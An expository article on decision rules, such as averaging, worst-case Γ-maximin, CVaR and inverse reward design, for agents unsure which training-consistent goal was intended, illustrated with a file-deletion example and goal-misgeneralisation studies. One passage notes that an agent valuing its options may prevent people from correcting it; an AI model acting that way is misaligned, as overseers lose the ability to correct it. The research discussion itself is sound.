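# Decision rules for acting when it is unclear which goal was intended

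## Several goals fit the training, and one choice must be made

People who build an artificial agent rarely write its goal down in full. They supply rewards, demonstrations or comparisons between behaviours, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent until it does well by that evidence. Several goals may fit the evidence equally well. The difference between them matters only when the agent reaches a situation in which they favour different actions. The agent must then choose, even if it chooses to do nothing.

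Decision theorists and AI researchers have proposed several rules for choosing in this situation. An agent can average over the candidate goals, guard against the worst case, keep its largest possible shortfall small, or only rule out actions that no reasonable view of the goals supports. It can also hand the choice to a person, or ask before it acts. The rules use much the same inputs: a list of candidate goals, a score for each action under each goal and, for most of them, some indication of how plausible each goal is.

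### How training leaves the goal open

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a simulated mouse by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was in the upper right corner of every training maze. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It could still solve mazes, but it had learned to go to the corner, when its trainers meant it to go to the cheese.

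Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which designers give the agent an imperfect proxy for what they want. In the maze, the agent was rewarded for getting the cheese, which is what the designers wanted and not a proxy for it, but the reward still fit two possible goals.

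In a variant of the experiment, it is harder to say which goal is the right one. The researchers rewarded the mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in about 89% of 102 runs. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training record is consistent with both goals.

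A *goal hypothesis* is a candidate for the goal the designers intended, written as a function that scores outcomes. The *training-consistent goals* are the goal hypotheses that fit the training data or feedback equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition precise. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if they have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations that training covers. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does from what it observes. The paper's example is an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to mark computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label in training is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" fit equally well. The two goals favor different labels only when the engineer would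 miss flaws in the code.

Friedl and colleagues also prove a result about training procedures that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the rival goal leads to very poor results by the designers' standard somewhere outside training, such a procedure may produce an agent that pursues the rival goal there. This establishes only a possibility, since real training procedures are more likely to produce some agents than others. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show that ordinary training can end in the wrong goal even when some training situations separate the goals, if those situations are rare enough. An agent that gets only those situations wrong loses so little reward that training may stop without correcting it. As a remedy, they propose training to minimize the agent's largest shortfall.

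When several goals fit the training data, something other than that data determines which one a model learns. Langosco and colleagues expect it to be the one that is easier to learn, for instance because it rests on simpler features. In a language-model experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), earlier training determined the goal. The models chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. One model first trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another trained on the same number of tokens about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 sample choices in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. On new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second took the profitable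 option 92% of the time.

The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 2% of the samples (164) with cases that favoured the opposite motivation, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in one model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the other. The experiment is set in a fictional world, so these percentages are no guide to how deployed assistants behave, but Langosco and colleagues saw similar sensitivity in an earlier experiment. They trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the end instead. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often.

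Designers can sometimes resolve an ambiguity with little effort once they know about it. Ambiguities that nobody foresaw are harder to handle, and predicting them is still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates how to predict, from an agent's training history, which goal it will pursue in new environments.

### What feedback fixes and what it leaves free

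Reward learning methods infer a reward function, a numerical score for each step an agent takes, from demonstrations or from people's comparisons between behaviours. For this large family of methods, more data of the same kind cannot settle which goal was intended. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ng and Russell acknowledged this difficulty in 2000, in the first paper to set out formally how to infer rewards from behaviour.

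Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far the ambiguity extends. They assume unlimited data and ask which changes to a reward function would leave all of that data exactly as it was. The data then fix the reward only up to a class of equivalents. One such change is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (zero to a terminal state), and let γ be the discount rate at which later rewards count for less. Then replace the reward R₁ for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

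R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel in sequence along any path, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The total for every course of action from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Another change moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose an action leads to result A half the time and result B half the time. One reward function gives 1 for either result, and a second gives 2 for A and 0 for B. Both average 1, so no demonstration in that environment can distinguish them. But in an environment where the same action always leads to B, the first function gives the action 1 and the second gives it 0.

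Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a data source cannot rule out this kind of redistribution, the learned reward for an action could be anything wherever the new environment responds differently to that action. The result is this strong only because rewards can depend on the state that follows an action, which simpler formulations do not allow. The ambiguity matters less if the environment stays the same. Most of the data sources they study, if rich enough, then suffice for computing an optimal policy, because the reward functions still consistent with the data all lead to the same behaviour.

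Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that rules out some reward functions. The functions that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set, and each is equally plausible as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. An agent built this way never faces a choice between goals, because its designers' algorithm has already made it. A decision rule can help only if the agent considers the functions in the feasible set and they include the intended goal or something close to it.

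### Uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about the world

An agent can be unsure what its actions will cause or which results its designers want. Friedl and colleagues formalize this distinction by splitting a training environment into a descriptive part, which covers how things are and what causes what, and an objective, which scores the results. The mouse had no trouble with the descriptive part.

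*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses the example of a customer-service agent that handles refunds. The agent may be unsure of the facts, such as whether the product is faulty or the customer is telling the truth, and having the product sent back would help to establish them. It may also be unsure of the goal, which depends on how much the company cares about cash compared with keeping to its own refund policy. Inspecting the product can't settle that, so evidence about the goal has to come from what people say, write or do. In the paper's assistance problem, only the human knows the scoring function at the start.

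Much of the theory of decision under uncertainty was written about uncertainty in the world, but its formal methods also apply to uncertainty about goals. In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018), each decision yields a gain that depends on an unknown quantity, such as the result of a coin toss. That quantity can also be the goal the designers had in mind. Troffaes assumes that the decision does not influence the unknown quantity, and this holds here too. For example, deleting a file today does not change what its owner wanted yesterday.

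### A running example: old files still in use

An engineer trains an agent to clear old files from a company's storage. Nobody uses any of the old files in training, and the agent earns reward for deleting them. "Free up space" and "remove what nobody uses" fit this training equally well. After training, the agent finds a batch of old files that people still open every day. It knows that the files are in use, so it is uncertain only about the goal. It can delete the files, move them to a compressed archive from which users can recover them after some delay, or leave them where they are.

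| Action | Score under "free up space" | Score under "remove what nobody uses" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 0 |
| Archive | 6 | 2 |
| Leave | 3 | 5 |

Delete is best for freeing space, Leave is best for removing only what nobody uses, and Archive is second best for both. No action does at least as well as another under both goals, so the table alone doesn't rule any out.

The scores show only how the actions compare within a column. The 3 for Leave places it 7 points below Delete and 3 below Archive; it does not mean that leaving a file frees three units of space. If "free up space" were the true goal, a column reading 100, 60 and 30 would describe it equally well. As Skalse and colleagues note, even complete knowledge of someone's preferences between gambles does not determine the zero point or the unit of that person's scale. Troffaes assumes one fixed scale for all gains, which is natural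 when a single person's winnings depend on a coin. Here each possible goal has its own scale, so comparing a gap in one column with a gap in the other requires someone to decide how to convert between them. The table assumes that one point counts the same in both columns, and a different conversion could change which action some rules select.

The agent can do one of three things. It can *act* by choosing from the table, which includes leaving the files alone. It can *defer* by letting a person make or veto the choice. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, the human who receives a deferred decision can either allow it or switch the agent off. Or the agent can *ask* for information about the goal, which might take a minute of an engineer's time, and then choose for itself.

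### Weightings, credal sets and lower expectation

A *weighting* is a probability distribution over the goal hypotheses. With two hypotheses, it puts weight p on "free up space" and 1 − p on "remove what nobody uses".

The training record does not help in choosing p. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two goals' weights after training equals their ratio before training, multiplied by how many times more probable the record is under one goal than under the other. For training-consistent goals, that factor is 1. A million more examples of unused files would not change p, so any precision in p has to come from another source, such as a preference for simpler goals or knowledge of what companies usually want from their storage.

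In cases like this, some philosophers and statisticians decline to name one number. They describe the agent's opinion with a set of probability distributions, which Isaac Levi named a *credal set*. Here it is the set of weightings that the agent treats as admissible when the evidence does not single one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. Defenders of a single number reply that a reasoner lacks one only because of limits on computation and self-knowledge. Their opponents hold that even an ideal reasoner could lack one where the evidence is thin, and that inventing it would misstate the evidence. The second position is clearly appealing when the training cannot separate the goals, although a designer who knows the client well may well have grounds for a narrow range or even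 a single value.

The simplest way to obtain a credal set is to put bounds on probabilities. In Troffaes's coin example, we know only that the chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, so the set contains every distribution within those limits. For the files, we can let p range from 0.3 to 0.7.

The other way, *ε-contamination*, starts from a best guess and asks how far to trust it. In the notation of Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, the set contains every distribution of the form

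π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the best guess, q is a contaminating distribution and ε, a number from 0 to 1, reflects the uncertainty in the guess. Statisticians use such sets to see how far a conclusion depends on its starting assumptions; Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, for example, studied the range of final probabilities that a whole class of starting distributions can produce. At ε = 0 only the best guess remains, and at ε = 1, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes, the ambiguity is complete. Sivaganesan and Berger restrict q to distributions with a single peak. For the files, q can be any weighting at all.

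The lowest probability that the set allows for an event is (1 − ε) times the best guess, and the highest is that figure plus ε (*Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, 2026). With a best guess of 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the lowest is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the highest is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is the same range as for the files. The methods always agree in this way when there are only two goals. Even Troffaes's lopsided coin is a contaminated best guess, of about 0.48 with ε = 0.42.

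With three or more goals, contamination by any weighting gives every goal's weight a range of the same width, ε, while direct bounds can be narrow for one goal and wide for another. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) describes a way to combine several people's different best guesses by contaminating each guess separately and then taking the smallest set that contains all the results and every mixture of them.

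Under a set of weightings, an action has a range of expected values. Delete scores 10 with weight p and 0 with weight 1 − p, so its expected value is 10p, which runs from 3 to 7 as p goes from 0.3 to 0.7. The *lower expectation* of an action is its smallest expected value under any weighting in the credal set, which is 3 for Delete. Expected value changes linearly with p, so the minimum is always at one end of the range, and only the two ends need checking. The contamination formula also gives 3, by adding 0.6 times the expected value at the best guess (5) to 0.4 times the worst score (0). The weighting that produces the minimum can differ between actions. Delete's expected value is lowest at p = 0.3, when "remove what nobody uses" carries the most weight, and Leave's is lowest at p = 0.7.

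## Averaging over the goals with a single weighting

The averaging rule needs only one weighting. The agent multiplies each action's scores by the weights of the goals, adds the results and chooses the action with the highest total. For the files, with weight p on "free up space", the expected values are:

- Delete: 10p
- Archive: 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p
- Leave: 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p

Delete and Leave tie when 10p = 5 − 2p, or p = 5/12 (about 0.42). The agent deletes the files above that value and leaves them below it. It never archives them, because Archive beats Delete only when p is below 1/3 and beats Leave only when p is above 1/2. At equal weights, Delete scores 5 and the other two options score 4 each, so the agent deletes files that people open every day, despite an even chance that the designers wanted to keep them.

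Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways of acting when demonstrations fit many reward functions: adopt any one of them, keep the largest shortfall small, or average them. They favour averaging as a compromise between the optimism of adopting one reward function and the conservatism of preparing for the worst. Many Bayesians make the stronger claim that a rational agent must act as if it were averaging.

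### Savage's axioms

One argument for that claim starts from preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed known probabilities and derived a utility scale from a person's choices between gambles. The statistician Leonard Savage derived the probabilities as well. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), this justifies the use of subjective priors in statistics.

Savage's theorem concerns *acts*, each of which has a consequence in every possible *state* of the world. Anyone whose preferences between acts obey the axioms ranks them exactly as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. When there are finitely many possible consequences, the axioms number six, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* notes. In plain words:

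1. The person can compare any two acts (*completeness*), and the comparisons never run in a circle.
2. States in which two acts have the same consequence make no difference to which act the person prefers (*separability*).
3. The person ranks consequences the same way whichever state turns out to be the true one (*state-independence*).
4. Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
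5. The person prefers some act to some other.
6. The states divide so finely that changing an act's consequence on any one small piece never overturns a strict preference.

The name "sure-thing principle" often refers to separability alone. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage introduced the principle as an informal idea about dominance, which motivates both separability and state-independence.

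State-independence can fail when the states are goals. Deleting a file in daily use is a good result if the designers wanted to free space and a bad one if they wanted only unused files gone, so the ranking of consequences depends on the state. The theorem applies only if we describe each consequence by how well it serves the true goal, on the common scale assumed in the table.

The statistician Dennis Lindley held that anyone who rejects the Bayesian conclusion must say which axiom is unacceptable. Some critics reject completeness. If an agent is indifferent between Delete and Leave, raising Delete's score from 10 to 10.1 should make it prefer Delete. An agent that has no idea which goal the designers meant could reasonably stay undecided after such a small change, so it is not indifferent.

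Others reject separability. A commenter on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* gives the example of an urn with 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. Someone may prefer betting on red to betting on green, yet prefer betting on "green or blue" to betting on "red or blue". Adding blue to both bets reverses the preference, which separability forbids. No single probability for green fits both choices, since one requires it to be below 1/3 and the other above. In both cases, the person chose the bet with known odds. The commenter sees nothing irrational in this, and it is hard to say what the person did wrong without assuming that green already had a precise probability.

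### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does not rely on Savage's axioms, states that under certain conditions every undominated option is best under some weighting of the goals. An option is *dominated* if another option does at least as well under every goal and better under at least one. These conditions hold when there are finitely many goals and actions and the agent can choose at random between actions, with any odds. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treats this finite case. With infinitely many goals, the theorem may also need limits of weightings.

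In the files example, each action is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its score under "free up space" and whose vertical coordinate is its score under "remove what nobody uses". Delete is at (10, 0), Archive at (6, 2) and Leave at (3, 5). By randomising among these actions, the agent can reach any point in the triangle they form. Each weighting corresponds to a direction, and the averaging rule picks the point that lies furthest in that direction. The undominated points form the triangle's upper-right edge, from Delete to Leave, and each of them lies furthest in some direction.

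Archive lies below that edge. A fair coin toss between Delete and Leave averages 6.5 under one goal and 2.5 under the other, which beats Archive's 6 and 2. If the agent cannot randomise, or its owners would not want it to decide at random what happens to their files, no remaining option dominates Archive, and the theorem gives no reason to reject it.

The theorem also does not determine which weighting to use. Always deleting is best for every p from 5/12 to 1, and always leaving is best for every p from 0 to 5/12, so an agent can follow either policy and be undominated.

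An agent can choose as if it were averaging over the goals without holding a weighting. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that someone who follows Wald's minimax rule, which guards against the worst case, still chooses as if maximising expected utility. If the agent sets its odds of deleting the files to make its worst expected score as high as possible, it deletes them with probability 1/6 and leaves them otherwise, for an expected score of about 4.2 under either goal. That choice is optimal only under the weighting p = 5/12. But if Leave scored 4 instead of 3 under "free up space", the same method would produce a choice that fits only p = 5/11. The agent would have learned nothing new about what the designers wanted, so p can hardly be its opinion about that.

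Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that dominance arguments show that an agent should behave in a way some weighting could explain, which leaves a very wide range of beliefs and decisions open. They argue that narrowing this range requires principles that are not about performance, such as treating like possibilities alike or preferring simpler hypotheses. One commenter on *Winning isn't enough* objected that an agent might have to bet on any question, so it must commit to odds in advance to avoid a dominated policy, and those odds must then be among the beliefs it regards as reasonable. Even if that is right, it shows only that the credal set contains those odds, and it may contain other weightings too.

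Whether an agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser also depends on when it commits. A person who dislikes unknown odds and knows the price when trading may refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) shows that this difference disappears if people trade through limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell at a stated price or better.

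### Averaging over goals amounts to having one goal

Uncertainty about the goal matters little for an agent that averages over the possible goals. Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that the policy with the best average result over a distribution of reward functions is the optimal policy for the average reward function.

The proof is short. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and let w(s) be the expected number of times a policy visits s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of w(s)R(s) over all states. The visits depend on the policy and the environment, and the goal has no effect on them. Taking the expectation over goals therefore changes only the rewards:

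E[Σ w(s)R(s)] = Σ w(s)E[R(s)].

The right-hand side is the policy's value under the average reward. Both sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both. It also has the smallest expected regret, because the best score attainable under each goal does not depend on what the agent does. (The policy with the smallest *largest* regret can be a different one.)

Lazzati and Metelli show that the result holds for any weighting of the reward functions, and also when the agent must keep within a budget. They then derive the average goal when the only evidence is demonstrations from an expert who acts optimally. With the weighting they propose, the average goal gives a reward of 1 for doing what the expert did in a state the expert visited, and 0 for doing anything else there. In one simulation, they reversed the arrow controls of a small grid world, so that the command for "right"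 moved the agent left. The averaging agent still tried to repeat the expert's commands. Averaging over every goal that could explain the expert's behavior had made the agent imitate the expert, and imitation may serve none of those goals well.

### Where an averaging agent's caution comes from

If nothing more can be learned about the goal, an averaging agent behaves the same way as an agent that is certain of the average goal, so its uncertainty does not make it hold back. At p = 0.5, an agent unsure which of the table's two columns is correct deletes the files, as does an agent certain that the correct column reads 5, 4 and 4.

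The agent may look cautious if an action would be a disaster under one of the goals. If Delete scored −20 instead of 0 under "remove what nobody uses", the agent would delete the files only if p were above 11/13, or about 0.85, and would archive them for p between 1/2 and 11/13. An agent certain of the average goal would do the same, so this caution comes from the size of the possible loss.

Expecting to learn the goal changes the agent's behaviour in a way that no fixed goal over the same three actions can reproduce. Suppose p = 0.5, an engineer will reveal the intended goal tomorrow, and waiting a day does not lower the score. If the agent leaves the files for now, it can take the best action tomorrow, which scores 10 or 5 depending on the goal, for an average of 7.5. Deleting today averages 5, so the agent waits, whereas it would delete the files if it were never going to learn the goal.

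Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, work this out for an agent that acts over many steps and learns the true goal at some later time. If the chance of learning it is c at every step, the agent should score each state s by

(1 − c) × (average reward in s) + c × (average, over the goals, of the best value attainable from s).

The second term rewards keeping options open. As the expected time of correction approaches infinity, the agent's best strategy becomes maximising the average reward.

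In two small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with one that was penalised for changing how well it could pursue other, randomly chosen goals. They drew 1,000 possible true goals and revealed the goal halfway through each 20-step run. The penalised agent did better on 780 of the goals in the world where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, but on only 493 in the world where it could bump into a person. They could not explain the difference. They also warn that an agent that values its options may prevent people from correcting it. The off-switch game, a model in which a human can veto the agent's action, depends on the human knowing something the agent does not.

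### Whether a single weighting claims too much

The main objection to the averaging rule is that it requires a more precise weighting than the training data can justify. An agent deletes the files if it sets p to 0.5 and leaves them if it sets p to 0.4, but the training data supports both values equally.

If we weight the goals equally, the agent's choice depends on how we list them. With two goals, equal weights give p = 1/2 and the agent deletes the files. But "remove what nobody uses" could mean "remove what nobody has opened this month" or "remove what nobody will need again". If we list these readings as separate goals and both give the scores in the second column, equal weights on the three goals give p = 1/3 and the agent leaves the files. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same point about a factory that produces cubes with sides of up to one metre. Half the cubes have sides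 under 50 centimetres if every side length is equally likely, but only a quarter do if every face area is equally likely.

Lazzati and Metelli find this problem in the standard flat prior for reward learning, which gives equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1. Before anyone has seen the expert act, this prior makes some behaviours more probable than others, and so encodes prior knowledge "which we do not possess". Their alternative makes every behaviour equally probable in the training environment, but may not do so in a different environment. A preference for simpler goals has a similar problem, because which goal is simpler can depend on the language used to describe them.

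A Bayesian can reply that doubt about the weights belongs in the model too. The agent can hold a prior over weightings instead of fixing p, for example an even chance that p is 0.3 or 0.7. This helps if the agent can gather evidence about the weights. An agent divided between 0.3 and 0.7 will revise its weighting if it learns what other companies wanted from similar tools, whereas an agent certain that p is 0.5 will not.

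For a choice the agent must make now, however, the prior over weightings is equivalent to a single weighting, their average. Delete's expected value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5, the same as at p = 0.5, and every other action's value also matches its value there. The even odds between 0.3 and 0.7 also need a justification, and if the evidence was not enough to choose between those values, it did not determine the odds either. A further prior over the odds would need a justification too.

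Defenders of precise belief also point out that skilled forecasters who give exact probabilities for political events do much better than chance, and that replacing their numbers with wide ranges might throw information away. This is good evidence for precision where forecasters can check their predictions against events, but training provides no comparable check on the weights given to training-consistent goals.

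Another defence is that the agent has to do something with the files, so its choice reveals a best guess. But a person forced to name a number may not believe it, and can choose for other reasons, such as a rule against destroying what others rely on. A stronger defence is that a range needs two numbers, and 0.3 and 0.7 may be as arbitrary as 0.5. A range does at least show which conclusions depend on the arbitrary choice of weight. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 includes 5/12, so what the agent knows about the goal doesn't settle whether Delete or Leave has the higher expected value.

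## Guarding against the worst plausible weighting

The worst-case rule does not require the agent to settle on one weighting. It selects the action with the highest lower expectation, and statisticians and philosophers call it *Γ-maximin*. With C for the credal set, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

min over P in C of E_P[score of a].

For the files, where p runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the figures are:

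| Action | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 3 (at p = 0.3) | 7 (at p = 0.7) |
| Archive | 3.2 (at p = 0.3) | 4.8 (at p = 0.7) |
| Leave | 3.6 (at p = 0.7) | 4.4 (at p = 0.3) |

The agent leaves the files, whereas an averaging agent with p = 0.5 deletes them. The result depends on how wide the credal set is. If p runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, Delete guarantees 4 and Leave guarantees 3.8, so an agent following the worst-case rule deletes the files too. For a range centred on 0.5, Leave has the higher guarantee only if the range extends more than 0.125 to each side.

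The agent can do better with the lottery from the discussion of Wald's theorem. Deleting the files with probability 1/6 guarantees an expected score of 25/6, or about 4.17, under every weighting. This beats Leave's 3.6 because each action does well under the goal where the other does badly. But the agent has to stick to the result of the draw. If the draw selects Delete and the agent applies the rule again, it compares 3 with 3.6 and leaves the files.

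### From Wald's rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Wald's original rule uses no probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is best. For the files, this means comparing the worst outcomes of 0, 2 and 3. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) places the rule among several that researchers at the Cowles Commission in Chicago devised for people who cannot assign even subjective probabilities. Wald's rule is the special case of Γ-maximin in which the credal set contains every possible weighting. If the set contains only one weighting, Γ-maximin becomes the averaging rule.

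Robust Bayesian statisticians, including James Berger, studied the procedure that minimizes the largest expected loss over a class of prior distributions, Γ. When Γ is an ε-contamination class, this procedure is a compromise between averaging at the best guess and Wald's rule, and a larger ε brings it closer to Wald's.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had done for expected utility. They weaken *independence*, the counterpart of Savage's separability when people can mix acts by lottery. Full independence means that someone who prefers act f to act g also prefers a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is constant, with the same result in every state. They also add *uncertainty aversion*, which means that a mixture of two equally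 good acts is at least as good as either.

The file example shows why the third act must be constant. The agent prefers Leave, which has a lower expectation of 3.6, to Delete, which has 3. If we mix each half and half with Leave, the preference reverses. The mixture of Delete and Leave scores 6.5 under one goal and 2.5 under the other, so its lower expectation is 3.7, while Leave mixed with itself stays at 3.6. This happens because mixing in Leave offsets some of Delete's possible loss. If we instead mix both with an act that scores 4 under either goal, the lower expectations become 3.5 for Delete and 3.8 for Leave, and the agent still prefers Leave.

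Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the other usual requirements, including completeness. They prove that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they rank acts by lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, the preferences determine that set uniquely. In *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) derive the same rule in Savage's setting, where acts involve no built-in lotteries. They explain uncertainty aversion as a preference for results that vary less across states, which leaves a person less exposed to doubt about each state's probability. Their axioms also rule out preferences that depend on the state, so applying them to goals again requires a common scale.

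The theorem is a weaker argument for caution than it may seem. The axioms permit the worst-case rule but don't require it, since an agent that averages with a single weighting also satisfies all of them. The theorem's set of weightings also describes how a person chooses, and it may be narrower than the set the evidence supports. For example, an agent whose evidence allows any p from 0.3 to 0.7 could satisfy every axiom while using only the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and it would delete the files.

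### Softer versions of the rule

Γ-maximin ignores everything about an action except its worst expected value. It makes no difference to the choice that Delete could be worth 7 and Leave at most 4.4. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving some weight to the best case as well. Applied to a credal set, with λ for the weight on the worst case, his criterion scores an action as

λ × (lowest expected value) + (1 − λ) × (highest expected value).

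Delete scores 7 − 4λ, Archive 4.8 − 1.6λ and Leave 4.4 − 0.8λ. Delete wins if λ is below 0.8125, and Leave wins if it is above. With two goals, setting λ to 0.5 always gives the same scores as averaging at the midpoint of the range for p, which here is 0.5 because the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Since the winner depends on λ, a designer who adopts this rule has to defend a value of λ as well as a range for p, and the training data provide no evidence about λ.

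*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, starts from one weighting and averages only the worst part of it. At level α, it is the mean score over the least favourable fraction α of the probability. For scores that the agent wants to be high, the formula is

CVaR_α(a) = max over t of { t − E[max(t − score of a, 0)] / α }.

CVaR is the ordinary average at α = 1 and becomes more cautious as α decreases. In *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026), planners built on CVaR had less severe bad outcomes than risk-neutral planners on standard test problems where the agent cannot observe its full situation.

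CVaR is also a form of Γ-maximin, because it equals the lowest expected value over all weightings that give no goal more than 1/α times its original weight. If p = 0.5 and α = 5/7, these are the weightings that give no goal more than 0.7. They make up the credal set for the files, so CVaR gives the same 3, 3.2 and 3.6. Leave has the highest CVaR for any α below 0.8.

An agent that may have the wrong goal should average over chance events within each possible goal, then apply CVaR across the goals. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this two-layer structure for uncertain environments with known rewards. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the unknown part of the model to be the reward. Most work on CVaR instead concerns bad luck or an uncertain situation. For example, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via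 CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) judges an action on the worst fraction of the states the agent might be in.

*Smooth ambiguity aversion*, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, uses a probability distribution m over the weightings themselves. An agent that simply averages over m ends up with a single weighting. To prevent this, the smooth rule passes each expected value through a concave function φ before averaging:

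V(a) = Σ m(P) φ(E_P[score of a]).

Since φ is concave, a loss in expected value under one weighting counts for more than an equal gain under another. In an example where p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, we can use φ(x) = −e^(−θx), where a larger θ means more aversion to uncertainty about p. At θ = 0.5, Delete is worth as much as a sure score of 4.13 and Leave as much as 3.96, so the agent deletes the files. At θ = 1, Delete is worth 3.67 and Leave 3.92, so the agent leaves them. As θ grows without limit, the rule approaches Γ-maximin over the weightings that m gives nonzero probability.

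### Inverse reward design: the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied worst-case planning to uncertainty about the goal. In its example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer never considers lava, so the reward function gives no sensible score for it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through the lava.

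Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment. For each candidate goal, it asks how much reward by that goal's standard it would earn in training if it followed the written reward. Call this V. The probability that a designer with that goal would have written that reward is proportional to

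exp(βV),

where β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution over the intended goal. Since the training map has no lava, V is the same whether the designer hates lava or likes it, and the written reward leaves the robot's opinion about lava where it started.

The exact calculation is impractical, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One used a sample of alternative rewards, and the other treated the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as β demonstrations from an expert.

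The robot next draws a set of candidate rewards from the posterior and plans for the worst of them:

choose the path that maximises min over sampled rewards of (total reward along the path).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected averaging because it amounts to planning with the mean reward, which discards the uncertainty the robot has worked out. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which extended the method to several training environments, planned with the mean for simplicity and acknowledged this drawback.

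The robot can judge a whole path by the one sampled reward function that scores it lowest, or it can take the lowest score separately at each step. Taking it at each step is more pessimistic, since no single goal may be that bad at every step, but Inverse Reward Design reports that it worked much better in tests. The paper suggests that this was because the number of samples was small. With a separate minimum at each step, the robot will avoid lava if any sample penalises it, whereas a single minimum for the path needs one sample that captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

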